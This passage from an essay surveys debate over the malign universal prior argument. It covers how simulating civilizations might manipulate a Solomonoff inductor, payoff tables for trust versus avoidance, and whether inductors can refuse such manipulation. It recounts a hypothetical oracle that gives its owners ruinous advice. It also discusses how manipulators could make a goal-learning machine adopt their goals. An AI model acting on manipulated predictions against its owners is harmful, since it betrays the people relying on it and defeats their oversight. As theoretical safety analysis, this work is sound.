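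This result holds only for a civilization that doesn't know its role or sets that knowledge aside. The inhabitants of Christiano's story have completed their physics and presumably know what they rely on for their own decisions. An evidential reasoner in their position compares a gain of 10*r* with a loss of 1, and writes if *r* is above 0.1. An updateless reasoner would still judge the policy as if it didn't know its role, and refrain. One civilization may also occupy both roles at different times. It might consult an inductor in haste when young, but after billions of years it knows it has survived that danger and can only gain from exploiting others that have not.

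### Who would still trust the prior?

The commenter replied that the victims could be as computable as the manipulators and differ only in being more naive. A naive agent works out which universes it is probably in but never checks whether anyone in them wants it to reach that conclusion. The commenter considers the victim a causal reasoner and the manipulator a functional one. Most designers of powerful agents would foresee the danger, but in some worlds the process that takes the place of evolution might never produce agents with good decision theory, which could leave whole worlds of easy targets.

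The commenter thought that many humans would also obey if they believed that simulators would punish them for disobeying. But manipulators would target only people who control something important, are clever enough to realize they might be in a simulation, and are not clever enough to ignore the threat. Few people may meet all these conditions.

Natural selection might reduce their number further. A commenter beneath *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* argues that anyone can rob an agent that takes such threats seriously. A stranger could demand $5, threaten to simulate endless torture if the agent refuses, and repeat this until the agent has nothing left. Such agents would die out before they built anything. This is a good argument about creatures that meet many such strangers, but it is weaker for a machine built to make one enormous decision, because the machine did not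 evolve through natural selection.

In an addendum to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that he labels highly experimental, Xu treats humanity's reasoning as evidence of how civilizations elsewhere reason. If we decide that the universal prior is too dangerous to use, others may decide the same. If they do, nobody will use it, so nobody will spend resources on influencing it. Xu thinks this argument fails if civilizations in some universes don't notice the danger or can't coordinate to avoid it.

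His example is a universe with so much computing power that people could base decisions on a close approximation of the prior as soon as somebody discovered it. On Earth, 52 years passed between Solomonoff's publication and Christiano's warning, and we were safe mainly because nobody could run anything close to the real calculation. People with enough computing power could have given manipulators control over their future within a week of discovering the prior.

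Even these people might become manipulators later, if they survived, so both roles would still belong to the same kind of civilization. An exact inductor, however, can only exist in an uncomputable universe, so its owners can never manipulate anybody through the universal prior, and civilizations inside programs can never own one. nostalgebraist agreed that this would permanently separate the two roles, but his earlier argument about computability gave him another reason to doubt that civilizations inside programs could deceive the owners of an exact inductor.

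### An inductor with no place in the world

Another difference is that Solomonoff induction does not treat the inductor as part of the world. This led Cole Wyeth to take Christiano's argument more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, where he calls the inductor's universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria. The prior does not favor data from a robot's sensor over data from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so a hypothesis that puts the sensor on a robot needs extra bits to specify that.

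Wyeth compares the result to an argument that anyone who believes the mind is separate from the physical world should believe in God. The argument starts from the idea that it seems unlikely you would be a thinking being and not a rock. Perhaps, then, a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you because you resemble him, so you should work out what he wants and do it, in case he overturns the natural order to punish you. We can answer that only a thinking being could wonder about this, so being one is unsurprising. Solomonoff induction has no equivalent answer, and Wyeth thinks that wrongly treating "running inside of a robot" as surprising could lead it to strange conclusions.

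This also affects the symmetry. An agent can reason that others like it face the same choice only if it models itself as a reasoner in a world with other reasoners. The inductor, unlike the manipulators, has no such model, so it can't apply nostalgebraist's argument. Its owners still can, if they think of the argument before they act on its predictions.

Wyeth still doubts that manipulators gain much from this. Intelligent life has spread throughout Adversaria, so a program for Adversaria's physics comes close to defining intelligence. A description of the sensor in Predictoria could use that definition to pick out a planet with intelligent life. Wyeth concludes that the intended model can't need many more bits for this step than it takes to describe Adversaria. If he is right, the manipulators have nothing like the 400-bit lead in Christiano's example, and they could easily lose if few civilizations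 wanted to try.

He also expects the danger to fade with time. Someone in Predictoria who suspects a simulation has to consider when the simulators will intervene, and Wyeth expects them to choose moments that are simple to describe. Such moments become rare as the history grows. Only about two million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, which is about two in a million over a history of a trillion predictions. As more of these simple moments pass without an intervention, people in Predictoria should gradually conclude that none is coming. But the complexity of the moments grows very slowly, so the fear could affect their decisions, especially important ones, for many years.

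One obstacle Wyeth lists is that the inhabitants of Adversaria would have to care a great deal about influencing other mathematical universes. He suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake, but leaves the argument for another occasion. If it is a mistake, civilizations with billions of years to think may be the least likely to make it. Overall, he guesses that manipulation of the universal prior would not be a problem in practice.

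Kosoy is more worried in her review of Xu's post. She thinks any robust defence probably has to give up hypotheses that refer directly to the reasoner's own observations. An inductor that first described the world and then located itself in it would no longer assign a low probability to being a machine. It might also be able to infer that it is one of many reasoners with the same problem.

### Two ways to end up without manipulators

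The commenter and nostalgebraist described two possible outcomes in which nobody manipulates the prior. In the commenter's version, everyone knows that others could manipulate it, so anyone who relies on it first filters out suspicious universes, and would-be manipulators have no targets. In nostalgebraist's version, everyone relies on the unfiltered prior. They trust it because writing on channels uses up resources, and because a civilization that chose to manipulate others would in effect be choosing to be manipulated itself. The commenter had expected functional reasoners to be suspicious of the prior. But nostalgebraist thought they were the ones who could safely trust it, and the commenter agreed that this was possible.

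More invented figures show how the two outcomes differ. Suppose each civilization has one decision to make and one opportunity to manipulate another's. A civilization that relies on a prediction gains 2 units if the prediction is honest and loses 10 if it is false. Attempting manipulation uses 1 unit and gains 10 if the target relies on the prior.

| | Nobody manipulates | Everybody manipulates |
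|---|---|---|
| Nobody relies on the prior | 0 | −1 |
| Everybody relies on the prior | 2 | −1 |

Civilizations that decide independently wouldn't stay in either of the outcomes without manipulation. If nobody relies on the prior, nobody writes, so the first civilization to consult it gets an honest prediction and gains 2. If everybody relies on it and the inductors run their programs, the first civilization to write gains 9. When 10% of civilizations rely on the prior and one prediction in six is false, neither writing nor relying on the prior brings any gain on average, but there are still some manipulators and some victims. Manipulation can end completely only if civilizations expect others who reason as they do to change course with them.

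Universal trust is the better outcome, but a very small number of civilizations can ruin it if manipulators have a large lead over the intended model. Trust therefore requires practically every civilization, by weight, to reason the same way and reach the same conclusion, including those that will never rely on an inductor.

Universal avoidance has the opposite weakness, because a few careless users can make manipulation worthwhile. If writing takes a billionth of a unit instead of 1, a manipulator comes out ahead even if only one target in five billion relies on the prior. But avoiding the prior keeps a civilization safe whatever the others do, while trusting it means depending on all of them. In the example, a civilization should rely on the prior only if it is more than five-sixths confident that the prediction is honest. A cautious civilization that can't communicate with the others has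 good reason to avoid the prior, even if it thinks universal trust would be better for everyone.

### Can an inductor refuse?

A civilization might hope to use the prior and still give manipulators no reward. People known never to pay blackmailers have this kind of protection, since nobody gains by threatening them. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* applies the idea to inductors. The commenter argues that manipulators copy an agent's observations only if they expect this to influence the agent. If the agent's policy is to ignore them, they have no reason to copy anything, so the probability that they have done so is zero, and the agent can be confident that it is in the real world. On this view, the apparent defect in the prior comes from combining it with a bad decision theory.

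Another exchange reached the same conclusion. Suppose our universe has very simple laws and a centre that we can reach by rocket. We leave a plaque there that says the answer to every question is SpongeBob, a cartoon character. Anyone elsewhere who simulates our universe and reads its centre will find the plaque, look up the name and end up watching the cartoon. A critic objected that one civilization could achieve very little alone, so many would have to coordinate without communicating, by reasoning about one another's decisions. But an inductor that reasons in the same way would see this and would not change its behaviour, so they would never begin.

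Refusal has to be very reliable to deter anyone. If manipulators gain 10 units when the inductor gives in and use 1 unit to write, they will write if they expect it to give in more than 10% of the time. If writing takes only a billionth of a unit, they will write even if they expect it to give in once in five billion cases. For refusal to deter them, they also have to know about the policy, which means they must understand the inductor well enough to distinguish a real refusal from an empty one.

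The more basic difficulty is that the beliefs behind any such policy come from the same prior. The commenter who had proposed refusal answered that the agent could ask what would be true if it ignored the manipulators. A critic asked what ignoring them would mean. The agent's model of the world might begin to predict that nearly every available action leads to disaster. The prediction need not involve simulators, so the agent would see it as an ordinary forecast from the model it relies on for everything else and would not recognize a threat to refuse.

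An ideal Solomonoff inductor can't refuse in any case, because it doesn't choose its predictions. If the weights favour the manipulators, only the inductor's designers or the people who read its output can refuse.

A more flexible predictor might be able to refuse, depending on how its designers score it. The oracle from the previous section faces a million simulations for every real case. If it gives in to the simulators, it is right a million times and wrong once. If it can commit in advance to predicting as though there were no simulators, they have no reason to run the simulations, and it is right once and never wrong. A score that counts correct answers favours giving in, while one that counts mistakes favours refusing. But an oracle that takes the simulations as given and reports whatever it will most probably observe gives in under either score. Matolcsi's oracle works this way. It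 gives the humans bad advice, even though it understands that they would be cheated if they were real, because its only task is to predict.

A reader of Matolcsi's post proposes a remedy: have the oracle aim at accuracy only for its makers in the real universe, regardless of how well it does in simulations. The designers would then have to define which hypotheses count as simulations, and nobody has said how. A rule against every program that contains a civilization would also exclude the intended model, because it contains us. In another discussion of Christiano's argument, someone suggested that an AI could disregard simulation hypotheses, but withdrew the suggestion after realizing that somebody would have to define them formally.

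Refusal is also harder for a machine that doesn't yet know its own goals. An agent that knows what it wants can act as though it were in the real world, because its decisions there have much larger consequences. But if a machine has to learn its goals by watching humans, manipulators can show its simulated copies beings that look human and want what the manipulators want. If the machine thinks it is probably one of those copies, it may learn the wrong goals, and then it has no correct standard for judging the stakes.

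The machine could also stop and ask a human whenever its hypotheses disagree about what to do. A reader of Kosoy's review suggested this, and Kosoy saw two ways it could fail. If the slightest disagreement stops the machine, it will never do anything. If it tolerates small disagreements, it may ignore the true hypothesis because the manipulators' hypotheses are so much more probable. With the hundred-bit advantage she mentioned on the AXRP podcast, the true hypothesis would have a probability of about one in 10^30.

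An agent that gives in too easily might learn from experience. A commenter on Wyeth's post imagined aliens who credibly promise to run trillions of simulations of a causal reasoner and reward every copy that obeys. If the reasoner thinks that 99.9% of its copies are in these simulations, it will obey, even though it has no interest in acausal bargains. The reply was that the real agent would notice when the reward failed to arrive and revise its beliefs. Learning this way works less well for threats, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether the punishment was real. It also fails if the first act of obedience is irreversible, such as handing all power to a machine that serves the aliens.

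The inductor's owners have more freedom to refuse than the inductor does, and sometimes better evidence that they should. In Matolcsi's story, a poor farmer whose planet the oracle has given away asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle admits that this would be a good point if he existed, but it thinks the simulation contains only itself and the one sentence it has heard from him. The farmer's experience gives him a strong reason to reject the simulation hypothesis, but he can't pass that reason on, because the oracle would expect to hear the same words either way. He and the other owners can still ignore the advice, but if they can't tell which advice the simulators have influenced, they will have to ignore all of it on any question that simulators might care about.
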